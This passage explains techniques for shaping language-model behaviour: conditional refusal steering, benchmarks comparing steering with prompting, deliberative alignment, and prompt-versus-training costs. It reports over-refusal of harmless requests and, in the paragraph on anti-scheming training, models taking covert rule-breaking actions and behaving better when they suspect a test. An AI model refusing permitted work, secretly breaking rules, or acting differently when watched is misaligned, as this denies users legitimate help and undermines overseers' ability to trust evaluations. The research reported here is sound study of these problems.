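Added to every request, a direction for refusing makes a model refuse everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch. They compute a second direction **c** from examples of the requests in question, and apply the first only when the hidden state lines up closely enough with **c**:

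$$\mathbf{h}' = \begin{cases}\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v} & \text{if the similarity of } \mathbf{h} \text{ to } \mathbf{c} \text{ exceeds } \theta\\ \mathbf{h} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In one example, a small model with the refusal direction alone declined to name two countries that use the euro. With the switch added, it answered that question but still refused to write a story romanticizing suicide. A developer can combine several conditions so that the model refuses any request that matches at least one of them.

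The examples for this took little human effort to produce. For the refusal direction, the researchers combined 100 instructions with 100 pairs of typical openings, such as "Sorry, I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the condition, a model wrote 4,050 harmful requests in 45 categories. Writing or checking that many by hand would take an expert weeks.

Other directions need far fewer examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) used 144 examples for each of 500 concepts, half with the concept and half without. It steered two small Gemma 2 models to include each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated questions. A model judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the question, and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scores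 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (best of three methods) | 0.741 |
| Steering with a trained direction | 0.543 |
| Steering with the difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into individual features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) showed that this method can steer a model much better if labeled examples guide the choice of feature. Its performance then came close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but was still well below that of prompting.

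Prompting won even though it used none of the labeled examples. A language model wrote the prompt from the name of the concept. Prompting's lead over the trained direction was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion-parameter model. But every concept in the benchmark had a short description, which favors prompting. Steering might be more useful when experts can recognize a quality but can't describe it, but these experiments didn't test that.

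Newer steering methods have outscored prompting on the benchmark itself. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models for side effects on mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Steering also carried over less well to other languages. On the smaller model, prompting kept its full benefit on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while the difference of averages kept 46 percent.

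Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples. The difference of averages achieved much of its full effect with only a few examples, but that effect was small. The stronger trained methods needed more of the 144. Before collecting more labels, a developer can check whether a direction is likely to work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a direction is more likely to be reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point the same way as the average difference, and when the hidden states of the two groups are clearly separate.

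### From the prompt into the weights

If a long policy works in the prompt but is too expensive or unreliable to keep there, a developer can use it to produce training data and then remove it. OpenAI did this with its safety rules for the o-series reasoning models, in a method that Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024):

1. A reasoning model answers a user's request with the relevant part of the written policy in its prompt. Its reasoning discusses which rules apply.
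2. A judge model, which also sees the policy, scores the answers, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. The model trains on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that still sees the policy scoring the answers.

This is context distillation with a filter, and it teaches the model to recall the rules while it reasons. Nobody has to write example answers, so most of the human effort goes into the policy. The method also avoids much of the trouble with long lists of instructions, because each training example needs full details only for the rules that apply to it, and the model can learn all the rules over many examples.

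The resulting models were harder to trick into giving harmful answers than GPT-4o, and they refused fewer harmless requests. A simpler way to make a model safer, such as training it to refuse more often, would have made it harder to trick but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research used the method to train models not to deceive people or secretly break rules. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested the trained models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and this awareness made them behave better.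 Their behavior may therefore have improved less outside tests than in them.

The 2026 results of Kutasov and colleagues support training on reasons as well as actions, but the benefit depends on the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, demonstrations with written reasoning helped Qwen3-32B far more than Qwen2.5-32B. Both models did better when they were first trained on documents about the model spec.

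### When to train the guidance in

After enough requests, training a model takes less computation than giving it a long prompt each time. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so training once on the 3-million-token advice dataset that Kutasov and colleagues used takes about as much as reading 9 million tokens. A model with a 3,000-token prompt reads that many prompt tokens in 3,000 requests. Even if producing the data took ten times as much computation as the training, the prompt would take more computation overall after about 33,000 requests, which a popular service receives in minutes.

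The stronger reasons to keep guidance in the prompt are therefore to save people's time and reduce the risk of mistakes. A prompt suits guidance that is short, still changing or specific to one customer, because a developer can edit or delete it without affecting anything else. Training can have unintended effects. For example, the Google DeepMind model learned to ask for clarification about 1 + 1.

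Training is the better choice when the model needs many rules at once or has to behave well even if someone leaves out the instructions. It is necessary when the model can't do the task well no matter how clearly the prompt describes it, as with the short stories in Ye and Benton's experiments. The training has to target answers the model writes without the guidance, or the model may learn only to use the guidance better, as Song and colleagues found with critiques.

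A developer with few expert hours can start by putting written guidance in the prompt. If experts read a few dozen outputs and find that the guidance doesn't improve them, training on outputs produced with it is unlikely to help either. If it does improve them, the developer can use the same guidance to generate training data, and reuse it when a new model replaces the old one.
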